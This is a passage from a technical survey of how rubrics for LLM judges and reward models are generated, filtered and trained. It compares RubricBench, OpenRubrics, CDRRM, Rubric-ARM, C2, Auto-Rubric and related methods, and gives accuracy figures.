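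Skalnes and colleagues also ran their editing test on one criterion at a time. For 82–87% of the generated criteria that a response had failed, editing the response to pass the criterion didn't make it meet any more of the physicians' criteria. For 47–57% of the generated criteria that a response had passed, editing the response to fail the criterion didn't make it fail any of the physicians' criteria.

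Most of the generated criteria that a strong model's answer still fails concern things the physicians didn't list. These are the criteria that could guide improvement. This doesn't prove that they are wrong, because an edit that improved the answer in a way the physicians hadn't thought of would give the same result. Experts would have to judge the edited answers directly to find out.

Human-written rubrics are also imperfect. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares generated and expert rubrics for financial research. In one of the benchmarks it uses, the expert rubrics list many facts not requested in the query, so a generator that kept to the question would lose recall without having made a mistake. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks of another benchmark after finding vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision in its expert rubrics. When Skalnes and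 colleagues repeated Dhole and Agichtein's test with deliberately bad answers, the physicians' rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60% of the time.

### Two inverted verdicts

The clearest failures in RubricBench come from prompts with a faulty or incomplete premise. In one, a user asks for generic Java code that converts every SQL query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. No short program can do that. Response A presents a partial converter as complete. Response B says full coverage is infeasible and offers code for a subset of queries.

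The human rubric requires the response to admit that covering every case is unrealistic, state which queries it supports, and implement those. Only response B meets these criteria. The generated rubric instead requires the response to cover "all cases" and to use a particular parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. With this rubric, the judge accepts response A and rejects B as incomplete. The completeness requirement seems to have decided the result, since A uses simple pattern matching and so presumably fails the library criterion too.

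To correct this verdict, the generator would have to drop the false requirement as well as add the missing criterion. If it only added the criterion, and both had the same weight, B would earn credit for admitting the limit and A would keep its credit for claiming completeness, so the two would tie on that point. Recall doesn't measure false requirements, because it only counts the human criteria that are present.

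In the other case, the whole prompt is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. Response A asks for the rate and calculates nothing, while response B assumes 3% and gives a figure. The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing information, ask for it, and not calculate a specific figure from guessed values. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right given whatever the response assumes, so it ranks B higher.

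The human rubric's preference for A is reasonable. A single deposit of 120,000 with yearly compounding grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%, and the user may have meant regular payments or a loan instead. But the ban on calculating from a guess is a choice about how an assistant should behave, and some users would rather get a worked example with a clearly stated assumption and correct it afterward. RubricBench counts the faults in the SQL and savings rubrics as the same kind of error, although the SQL rubric contains a false requirement and the savings rubric reflects one side of a question on which reasonable people differ.

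### Why accuracy stops near 85%

With human rubrics, six of the seven judges score between 82% and 86%, and GPT-4o-mini scores 73%. To find out how much of the remaining error comes from the judges, Zhou and colleagues had people apply both kinds of rubric to a random 100 pairs:

| Who applied the rubric | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

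Gemini got 17 of the 100 pairs wrong with human rubrics. The comparison suggests that people would also get about 8 of these wrong, and that the other 9 or so were due to Gemini's errors as a judge. This split is rough because there are only 100 pairs, and Gemini's share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 18 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues collected examples of judges that had correct criteria but still made mistakes. In one, the rubric requires a complete replacement for a function that positions planets. The judge notes that response B supplies only a fragment, then picks B anyway for its better explanation. In another, the rubric asks for a screenplay featuring a real NFL quarterback. The judge finds that neither response features one and decides by counting how many of the other criteria each response meets, as if they all mattered equally. These mistakes are possible because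 the judge makes the final choice itself. Choosing by a weighted sum of the verdicts on each criterion, with a heavy weight on the essential one, would prevent many of them if those verdicts are right.

Some of the examples are harder to blame on the judge. For a question about drinking water, both responses meet every criterion, so the judge has to add another to choose between them, because the test requires a winner and the rubric doesn't provide one. The SQL prompt also appears among these examples, but here the mistake is choosing B, whose code compiles but leaves the conversion itself as comments. Either the benchmark contains two pairs for this prompt or the two accounts of it conflict.

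RubricBench attributes the ceiling partly to ambiguity that no rubric could remove. *Support Vector Rubrics* provides a way to check this, because it reports which pairs GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly with the human rubrics and which with the learned criteria:

| | Learned criteria right | Learned criteria wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human rubric right | 798 | 155 |
| Human rubric wrong | 152 | 42 |

The learned criteria were right on 152 (78%) of the 194 pairs that the judge got wrong with human rubrics, compared with 84% of the other pairs. If those 194 pairs were truly ambiguous, the learned criteria should have done little better than chance on them, so most of the errors seem to come from the human rubrics or how the judge applied them, rather than from the pairs. However, the learned criteria come from HelpSteer3, which is also a source of RubricBench's pairs, so they may reflect the tastes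 of HelpSteer3's labelers.

In one of the 152 pairs, the user asked for a short, polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human-written criteria on completeness favored a reply that was twice as long and raised topics the user hadn't asked about. For a piece of fiction, the verdict depended on whether the response named a particular breakfast food. Of the 42 pairs that both sets of criteria got wrong, 18 are matters of taste, 19 have criteria that the judge couldn't apply reliably, such as a multi-step chemistry calculation, and 5 are probably mislabeled. The matters of taste and probable labeling errors make up only 23 pairs, or 2% of the benchmark.

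### How far the gap generalizes

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can apply good criteria but cannot come up with them. Their experiment supports much of this. It changes only the rubric and keeps the same judge and pairs, so the rubric's content causes the difference on these pairs. People also did much worse with generated rubrics, which rules out the explanation that human wording is just easier for judge models to follow.

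The 27-point gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhou and colleagues chose the pairs in RubricBench to mislead judges. A generated rubric that rewards thoroughness will do badly when the longer response is usually the wrong one, but it may do well on ordinary pairs, where the more thorough answer is often better. If one ordinary pair in five resembled those in RubricBench, and generated and human rubrics did equally well on the rest, the overall gap would be about 5 points. Nobody can check this with the usual preference benchmarks, since they have no human rubrics.

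Those benchmarks do show that a self-generated rubric can be worse than none. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric across three general benchmarks and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote for itself. The drop was largest on ordinary pairs that it had judged well without a rubric. For example, accuracy on one set of chat pairs fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. The judge is instructed to use only the rubric and add no criteria of its own, which would explain the drop. If the rubric omits the point on which the responses differ, the judge has to ignore a difference it would otherwise have noticed. The same rule applies in RubricBench, so part of the gap there may come from restricting the judge to an incomplete rubric.

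*Support Vector Rubrics* also repeats the main experiment with other judges and a different instruction for writing the rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B, self-generated rubrics gave 59.0% and human ones 83.1%, a gap of 24 points, close to the original 28. But the benefit of a self-generated rubric over no rubric disappeared:

| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | −4.3 |
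| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | +7.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 60.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | −6.1 |

With self-generated rubrics, three judges improved, four got worse, and the average barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without a rubric was 56.1%, against 40.2% in the original study. The judge's instructions for this condition were almost the same in the two studies, so the difference probably comes from details such as the order of the responses or the treatment of unclear verdicts. This 16-point difference is larger than any benefit of self-generated rubrics in this table.

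Researchers also disagree about why the generated criteria are worse. *Support Vector Rubrics* argues that models describe good answers in general terms instead of looking for what separates two close ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because RubricBench's annotators, like the models, described what a good answer requires without seeing the responses, and their descriptions separated the pairs well. It seems more likely that the models misjudge what matters in a given request. That would also explain why a judge that compares the two responses directly, without a rubric, does about as badly as one that uses its own rubric.

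Newer and more elaborate generators have not closed the gap by writing better criteria from the prompt. Tkachenko and colleagues tested six methods, several of which also used sample responses. All scored between 52% and 60% on RubricBench, even after pairs with close scores were discarded. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026. With rubrics from a more recent generator, Claude Opus 5, Skalnes and colleagues found a small gain on HealthBench, equal to 11% of the physicians' criteria that the answers had previously missed.

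The gap can look much smaller when the rubrics serve as training rewards. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics generated with the help of reference answers worked about as well as those written by physicians. But the generators in RubricBench had no reference answers to work from.

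## Deriving criteria from a preferred and a rejected response

Like a reference answer, a preference pair can give a rubric generator information that the prompt lacks, and large collections of pairs already exist. In contrastive generation, the generator receives both responses and the labeler's preference, then writes criteria that would explain the choice.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, used this method to build a public collection of prompts with rubrics, first released in October 2025. They instructed GPT-4.1-mini to work in three steps. The model first turned every explicit demand in the prompt, such as a length limit, into a "hard rule". It then listed concrete reasons why the preferred response was better. Finally, it restated each reason as a "principle" that could apply to any topic. A criterion was invalid if it mentioned a name, number or fact specific to the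 topic.

In the earlier example of the two walking tours, comparing the responses might show that the rejected plan sends people back and forth across the city. The generator couldn't use that specific flaw as a principle, but it could write that the response should present its parts in a logical order. This abstraction keeps the criteria from requiring details that only the preferred answer happens to contain. It also tends to give the principles the generic wording that makes prompt-only criteria easy to pass. Since the hard rules come from the prompt, the comparison contributes only the principles.

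### Filtering the rubrics and training a generator

Some of these rubrics don't lead a judge to the preferred response. Tianci Liu and colleagues remove them with a preference-consistency filter. A judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and picks the better response. If P_i is the set of labeled pairs for prompt i, the rubric survives when

$$\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P_i}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\ell_{(a,b)}=\ell_{(a,b)}\big]\ \ge\ \tau$$

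where ℓ is the known preference, ℓ̂ is the judge's choice, and the threshold τ is 0.5. With one pair, the judge simply has to choose correctly. Some prompts come with a ranked list instead, and four ranked responses make six pairs. The judge then needs to get only three right, and the filter discards the individual pairs that it got wrong. A judge that guessed at random would pass half of the single pairs and about 66% of the lists of four, so passing once is weak evidence that a rubric is any good.

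The surviving rubrics become training data for a second, smaller generator, which sees only the prompt. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(R_t\mid x,\,R_{<t}\big)$$

where x is the prompt, R_t is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the rubric, and R_{<t} is everything before it. In words, the model learns to make each next token of the teacher's rubric as probable as possible. The two responses appear nowhere on the right-hand side, so the student must predict from the prompt what a comparison would have revealed. For a prompt that asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the trained generator wrote three hard rules that restate the request. It added five principles, including sensory language, a consistent tone and no unnecessary elaboration.

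Tianci Liu and colleagues also trained a judge on the rubrics. The generator and judge each have 8 billion parameters, and together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM. They tested it on ten sets of pairs from eight benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, FollowBench, PPE-IFEval, InfoBench, IFBench and HelpSteer3. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1%, and the best reward model of similar size averaged 61.7%. The gain is 8.4 percentage points, though the paper reports it as 8.4%.

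Rubric-RM leads that rival by an average of 13.0 points on the five sets that test whether a response follows precise instructions, but by only 3.7 on the other five. In the instruction-following sets, explicit demands usually decide which response is better, and a generator can find those in the prompt without comparing responses. The contrast between responses may therefore contribute less to the gain than the overall figure suggests. Rubric-RM also beat its untrained base model, which wrote and applied its own rubrics, by 12.4 points. But the two differ in the contrast, the filter and the fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributes.

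### Profiling each response before contrasting them

In *CDRRM*, Dengcan Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that writing criteria in one step produces too many. When they randomly deleted a few criteria from each rubric in existing training data and retrained the reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. They take this as a sign of redundancy. It could also mean that the reward model had learned to recognize preferred responses directly and made little use of the rubric.

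Their remedy is to have a large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, examine each response on its own before comparing the two. The teacher chooses the relevant dimensions from a list that includes factual accuracy, format, completeness and conciseness. For each finding, it must state whether the response passes or fails and how severe any failure is, quote the passage that shows this, and name the relevant requirement in the prompt. It then reads the two sets of findings and writes as few rules as it needs to tell the responses apart. A consistency filter like that of OpenRubrics removes rubrics that fail to reproduce the preference label.

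The profiling seems to matter a great deal. With the same untrained 8-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric written from profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The generator needed little data. It reached an average of 85.6% with 1,000 training examples and 86.0% with 12,000.

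These scores are not comparable with those of OpenRubrics, because the CDRRM generator reads both responses at test time as well as in training. It doesn't receive the label, but it can judge which response is better and write rules that favor it. In one test case, the user wants an executive summary of a marketing company's website. The preferred response is a short paragraph, and the rejected one is long and heavily formatted, and breaks off mid-sentence. The generator wrote two hard rules: the summary must not be cut off, and it must not contain headers or bullet points that the user didn't request. The first is a sound criterion that a prompt-only generator would be unlikely to produce. The second prohibits formatting because the rejected response used it, although many good executive summaries use headings.

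A rubric written for one pair is also awkward to reuse in training, because the scores in a GRPO group are hard to compare unless the same criteria apply to every response.

### Rewarding the generator for the right verdict

Imitation teaches a generator to write rubrics like the teacher's, whether or not those rubrics tell good responses from bad. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the generator based on the verdicts its rubrics produce. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to long research reports, where a rubric that suits one question may be useless for the next.

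They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, choose the better one. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The pairs are deliberately hard, since a filtering step kept only the two best reports for each question. The generator then writes several rubrics from the question alone, and each earns the reward

$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{judge}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

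where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The preference reward is +1 if the rubric gives the preferred report a strictly higher weighted score and −1 otherwise, so a tie costs as much as an error. For the judge reward, a language model rates the rubric itself for coherence, coverage and relevance to the question, without comparing any reports. The format reward is −1 if software can't read the rubric and 0 if it can.

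The table gives pair accuracy on held-out questions. Except in the first row, the generator is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Source of the rubric | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8 |
| Generator with no extra training | 58.5 |
| Generator fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge reward | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, preference reward | 64.8 |
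| Reinforcement learning, combined reward | 65.7 |

GPT-5's own rubrics reached 60.8%, so the smaller model learned something from the experts' preferences that it did not learn from imitating GPT-5. The last step in the table makes too small a difference to be strong evidence, because the test set has fewer than 600 pairs. The judge reward on its own raised accuracy about half as much as the preference reward did, which suggests that a rubric that a model judges sensible is only moderately more likely to agree with experts.

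Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other, as a practical ceiling, and conclude that their generator comes close to it. The true ceiling is probably higher. The generator has to match a majority of three, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so an individual expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time. (That figure is somewhat inflated, since each expert's vote helps to form the majority.)

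Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train the judge along with the generator. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts from models fine-tuned in the manner of OpenRubrics and pursues one goal for both:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o=o^*]\big]$$

Here θ_r and θ_j are the parameters of the generator and the judge. The generator writes a rubric from the prompt, the judge uses it to choose a response o, and o* is the labeled choice. If both models trained at once, each would have to adapt to changes in the other, so training alternates. The judge first learns from a fixed set of rubrics, then the generator learns with the judge frozen, and the cycle repeats. The judge also earns a reward for addressing every criterion before it decides.

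Training starts with the judge because the generator's updates are noisier. When the rubric is fixed, the only randomness in the judge's reward is whether it chooses correctly. The generator's reward has that randomness too, but it also depends on which rubric is sampled. Xu and colleagues prove that the generator's updates have higher variance early in training, under an assumption about the relative sizes of the two models' updates.

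On the ten test sets that OpenRubrics used, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM. Its average fell to 72.4% when the generator was trained first, and to 72.6% when the reward for addressing every criterion was removed. A single test of precise instruction following accounts for about three quarters of each drop, so the order of training may matter less in general than these averages suggest.

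Neither Rubric-ARM's shared goal nor the preference reward for research reports tests whether a criterion is a fair demand on the response. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this problem in supportive conversation, where a preference reward makes the rubric favor the better reply but doesn't ensure that the rubric's weights reflect the kinds of support in that reply. The paper adds a requirement that the kind of support most prominent in the preferred reply should get the highest weight. This ties the rubric more closely to the preferred reply, which helps only if the labeler chose that reply for that kind of support.

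Liu and Wang, who both worked on OpenRubrics, report that such a reward made their generator's rubrics less like experts' rubrics. They explain that a tie between the two responses earned no reward, and that hard rules, which the judge marks yes or no, often produce ties, while principles, which it scores from 0 to 100, rarely do. On chat prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 48% to 38%, and ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs. On instruction-following prompts, the generator dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

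### Helpful and misleading rubrics

The methods so far ask whether a judge reaches the right verdict with a rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, ask whether the rubric changed the verdict. For each pair, they compute how strongly a judge favors the labeled answer ℓ over the other answer ℓ′, first without a rubric and then with rubric r:

$$m_\varnothing=\log\frac{p(\ell)}{p(\ell')},\qquad m(r)=\log\frac{p(\ell\mid r)}{p(\ell'\mid r)}$$

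A rubric is helpful if m(r) is above both zero and m_∅, and misleading if it is below both. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 without a rubric, which makes m_∅ about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.80 is helpful (m = 1.39), and one that lowers it to 0.30 is misleading (m = −0.85). One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither (m = 0.20). The OpenRubrics filter would keep that last rubric, even though it lowers the probability of the correct answer, because the judge still picks that answer.

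Kawabata and Sugawara have a model write 16 rubrics for each pair of responses and keep the most helpful and the most misleading. They train a generator to prefer the helpful rubric to the misleading one. They also train a judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before it chooses a response. At test time, if the judge labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

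Their evidence that bad rubrics do harm comes from 300 hard pairs in RM-Bench. Each has a plainly written better answer and a more polished worse one. GPT-5 rated five rubrics per pair, and the selection required at least one good and one poor rubric for every pair. Two judge models, which had already learned to compare responses, then used each kind:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
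|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The judges did 11 to 12 points worse with poor rubrics than with no rubric. They clearly respond to a rubric's content, and the near-zero effect of a random rubric hides large gains and large losses. However, GPT-5 was shown which response was preferred when it rated the rubrics, and its ratings depended partly on how well each rubric separated the two responses. A rubric that favored the wrong response would therefore tend to get a low rating, so the rating method itself produces part of the gap. The result is better evidence that judges follow bad rubrics than that anyone could identify those rubrics in advance.

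The trained system's results bear on that second point because its judge has to assess rubrics without seeing the correct answer. When the share of poor rubrics on the same 300 pairs rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. Across four benchmarks, C2 averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. Removing the judge's ability to reject rubrics hurt accuracy more than using an untrained generator did. The weaker Tulu3 model sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and when 90% of the rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than a judge that accepted them all.

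### What a reproduced label proves

A consistency filter is meant to select rubrics that capture why one response is better, but a rubric may also pass because the judge would have chosen correctly without it. Kawabata and Sugawara found that most self-generated rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence. If a judge is right 61% of the time without a rubric, about 61% of rubrics that don't affect its choices will pass.

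A rubric may also just rationalize a preference that was already known. The OpenRubrics generator is given the preference its criteria have to justify, and the filter checks the criteria on the same responses they were derived from. *CDRRM* tries to prevent this by telling the teacher not to assume from any label which answer is better. However, the output template in the same instruction names answer A as the expected winner, which would reveal the label if A were always the preferred response.

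C2's training data show how easily a model can write rubrics to justify either verdict. Kawabata and Sugawara kept only pairs for which the 16 rubrics included at least one that led the judge to the answer labeled as preferred ("helpful") and one that led it to the other ("misleading"). This left 4,903 of 5,000 pairs (98%) with Tulu3 and 4,648 (93%) with Qwen3. If someone had reversed all the labels, a filter with 16 attempts per pair would have found rubrics to support nearly all the reversed labels too. OpenRubrics makes fewer attempts, but its generator is given the label, which makes it easier to write a rubric that supports it.

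Training a second generator on the prompt alone removes some of this problem. An excuse invented for one pair shouldn't help with new prompts, and the generators trained by Tianci Liu and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues both do better than untrained ones on unseen pairs. Liu and Wang also hide the label from the teacher, which writes the rubric from the instruction and then scores each response separately. They use the label only to decide which examples to keep. Of 41,388 pairs, 73.2% passed this filter. In about three quarters of the failures, the rejected response had scored higher.

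Some of those failures may involve good rubrics. Liu and Wang describe a prompt that requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Rubric-ARM wrote the correct hard rule, but its judge miscounted and chose the response with 13 over the one with 16 in every trial. A filter that relied on this judge would have discarded a correct rubric.

Hiding the label does nothing about a biased labeler. If the labeler preferred the overcrowded walking tour because it was longer, a rubric that rewards thoroughness passes and one that asks for a manageable pace fails. A generator trained on many such examples will learn to ask for thoroughness. Held-out pairs won't expose the problem if they come from the same labelers or from others with the same taste. It therefore matters who chose the preferred responses:

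| Preference data | Who or what chose the better response | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A language model | OpenRubrics, CDRRM, Rubric-ARM, C2 |
| Magpie | Models | OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM |
| Skywork-Preference | People for some pairs, models for others | OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM |
| Synthetic-IF | Programs that check each constraint | OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM |
| MegaScience and Medical-o1 | Two reward models | OpenRubrics, CDRRM |
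| Tulu 2.5 | People for some pairs, models for others | CDRRM |
| HelpSteer3 | People | CDRRM |
| Research reports | 16 experts | Lv and colleagues |

CDRRM took its pairs from OpenRubrics but lists slightly different sources for them. *OpenRubrics* calls its labels human preferences, but people chose the better response in only part of one of its six sources. The labels for the science and medical prompts come from reward models, whose bias toward length and formatting was one of the reasons for turning to rubrics. Tianci Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

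The results on length bias are mixed. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can avoid being swayed by length and formatting, and both CDRRM and C2 improve scores on it considerably. C2 reaches 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for the same base model trained without rubrics, although C2's labels come entirely from a language model. Accuracy should have fallen if C2's rubrics mainly rewarded length. But CDRRM and C2 both read the two responses before writing a rubric, whereas Rubric-RM's generator sees only the prompt. Rubric-RM scores 65.7% on the chat part of RM-Bench, barely more than the 63.9% of its untrained base model. On the chat pairs of RubricBench, which favor judges that can look past surface features, Liu and Wang measured 47.7% for Rubric-RM and 49.6% for Rubric-ARM, about chance. Reward models that use no rubric scored lower, at 39–46%.

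Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which they tested on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its win rate rose by 22.7 points, but by only 8.6 after a correction for length. A reward model without separate rubrics produced gains of 19.7 points before the correction and 6.5 after, so the rubrics did not cause the bias toward length, though they also did not remove it. Results on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, conflict. Xu and colleagues, using a different training method, found that correcting for style made the gain from Rubric-ARM larger. Liu and Wang trained with GRPO and found that the same kind of correction cut the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5.

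Before reinforcement learning, Liu and Wang's generator wrote rubrics that were closer to those of RubricBench's annotators than the contrastive rubrics are. On chat prompts, their F₁ is 32.1%, against 22.8% for Rubric-RM and 23.6% for Rubric-ARM. This fits the view that seeing the responses and the label distorts the criteria. But Liu and Wang also used a newer, stronger teacher, which reasoned at length before writing, and that alone could explain the difference.

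## Learning one shared set of criteria from many preferences

Several methods distill one set of criteria from many preference pairs and reuse it on new prompts, instead of writing a separate rubric for each prompt. They do this because a rubric that explains one preference may fit only that pair, which is less likely for a criterion that picks the preferred response in hundreds of unrelated pairs.

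With a shared set, no rubrics need to be generated at test time, and people can read and correct all of the criteria, which isn't practical with tens of thousands of separate rubrics. The drawback is that each criterion has to suit many prompts. For example, a shared set might include a criterion that a response should respect the limits implied by the user's situation, but the judge has to work out that a walking tour for the elderly should avoid stairs.

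The approach goes back to *Inverse Constitutional AI* by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024). In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model judges responses by it. Findeis and colleagues start from existing judgments and look for the list c of at most n principles that best lets a model M reproduce them:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

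where p_o are the original preferences and p_M(c) are the model's choices when it follows c. A model proposes principles for each pair, and the algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests every remaining principle on the training pairs. It discards those that don't improve agreement or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

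Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels on 65 pairs and learned principles from them. GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels on 27% of new pairs by default and on 66% when it was given the principles. With the original labels, which GPT-4o's choices already mostly matched, the principles made almost no difference.

A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model using a set of learned principles with a simple majority vote, in which each of the same principles counts as a vote for one response. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. Rewriting the weaker principles raised agreement to 78%. *Democratic ICAI*, another successor, has personas debate each pair of responses, on the grounds that a single explanation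 misses competing reasons.

### Auto-Rubric

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, first released in October 2025) introduces Auto-Rubric. A model reads a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred, then proposes criteria. A judge ranks the responses by those criteria. If the judge makes the wrong choice, Auto-Rubric sends the criteria back to the model with an account of the failure, for up to ten rounds, whereas a preference-consistency filter would discard them.

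On human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3, revision raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 86.1% to 95.8%. This is weak evidence that the criteria are good, because enough attempts will produce a rubric that supports almost any label. The quality of the final criteria therefore depends heavily on how the method selects from the resulting pool.

Auto-Rubric turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning, and looks for a set R with a high coding rate:

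$$C(R)=\tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\Big)$$

The columns of E_R are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, and ε is 0.5. The rate is higher when the vectors point in different directions. With vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at a right angle to the first, raises the rate to 1.10, but adding a copy of the first leaves it at 0.80. If the set already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07.

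Xie and colleagues processed ten pairs at a time. The gain from new criteria turned negative in the sixth batch, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs and kept about 60 criteria. A model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context. The algorithm had converged in the sense that new criteria had stopped adding variety, but the stopping rule doesn't test whether more pairs would have made the judge more accurate. However, five runs on different samples of pairs gave very similar accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

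The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), using criteria learned from HelpSteer3:

| Judge | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
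| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Auto-Rubric improved every judge, by 2.8 points on average. The older method gained 1.8 points on average and did better than Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-14B. Auto-Rubric led by 2.7 points with Qwen3-32B, but almost all of that lead came from one benchmark, JudgeBench.

Xie and colleagues instead emphasize that Qwen3-8B, using criteria learned from 70 preference pairs, scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, while a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. They describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% without a rubric, so the 70 pairs account for only 6.5 points. The judge also took a majority of ten votes on each question. The best trained reward model in the comparison averaged 90.9% on the four benchmarks, higher than any judge in the table.

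The learned criteria also worked as a training signal. Xie and colleagues had a judge use them to pick the better response in each pair, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer those responses. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 54.2%, or 57.0% after correcting for style. For a model trained with a leading reward model, the same correction lowered the win rate from 55.1% to 50.3%. The figures for this second model come from another paper, but the contrast suggests that the criteria did not mainly reward length or formatting.

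On RubricBench, by contrast, Gemini-3-Flash scored less than half a point higher with Auto-Rubric than with no rubric. This may not be a fair test of a shared set, because *RubricBench* probably had the method write new criteria for each prompt. The rubrics averaged 13.2 criteria per prompt, whereas one fixed list would have the same whole number of criteria every time.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the method to image generation and editing. It proposes and checks five rubrics for each labeled pair of images, then merges those that pass into one rubric per task. Adding the rubric raised the accuracy of three judge models by 1.7 to 6.3 points across four benchmarks. The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the images. A measure of this bias fell from 30–35 to 9–10 with rubrics guided by human preferences, but only to 28–32 with rubrics that used no labeled pairs. When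 an image generator was trained with the judge's choices as the reward, its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

### Support Vector Rubrics

*Support Vector Rubrics*, released in June 2026, uses a much larger bank of about 1,000 criteria. It learns which criteria to use for each prompt and how much weight to give each, and therefore how to combine criteria that conflict. The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends only on the examples closest to it.

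Training starts from 36,591 labeled response pairs in HelpSteer3. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better than the rejected one, and the method merges near-duplicates. To apply a criterion, the judge marks each of the two responses, a and b, as a pass or a fail, then picks the better one on that criterion. The score for criterion i, z_i, starts at +1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes, and 0 otherwise. The method then adds 0.25 if the judge picked a and subtracts 0.25 if it picked b.

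A small network, the selector, reads the words and two-word phrases in prompt x and gives each criterion a share α_i(x). The shares add up to 1, and most are exactly zero. Each criterion also has a weight w_i that is the same for all prompts. The margin between the responses is

$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

and a wins if F is positive. Suppose a is the sensible walking tour, b is the overcrowded one, and the selector picks three criteria:

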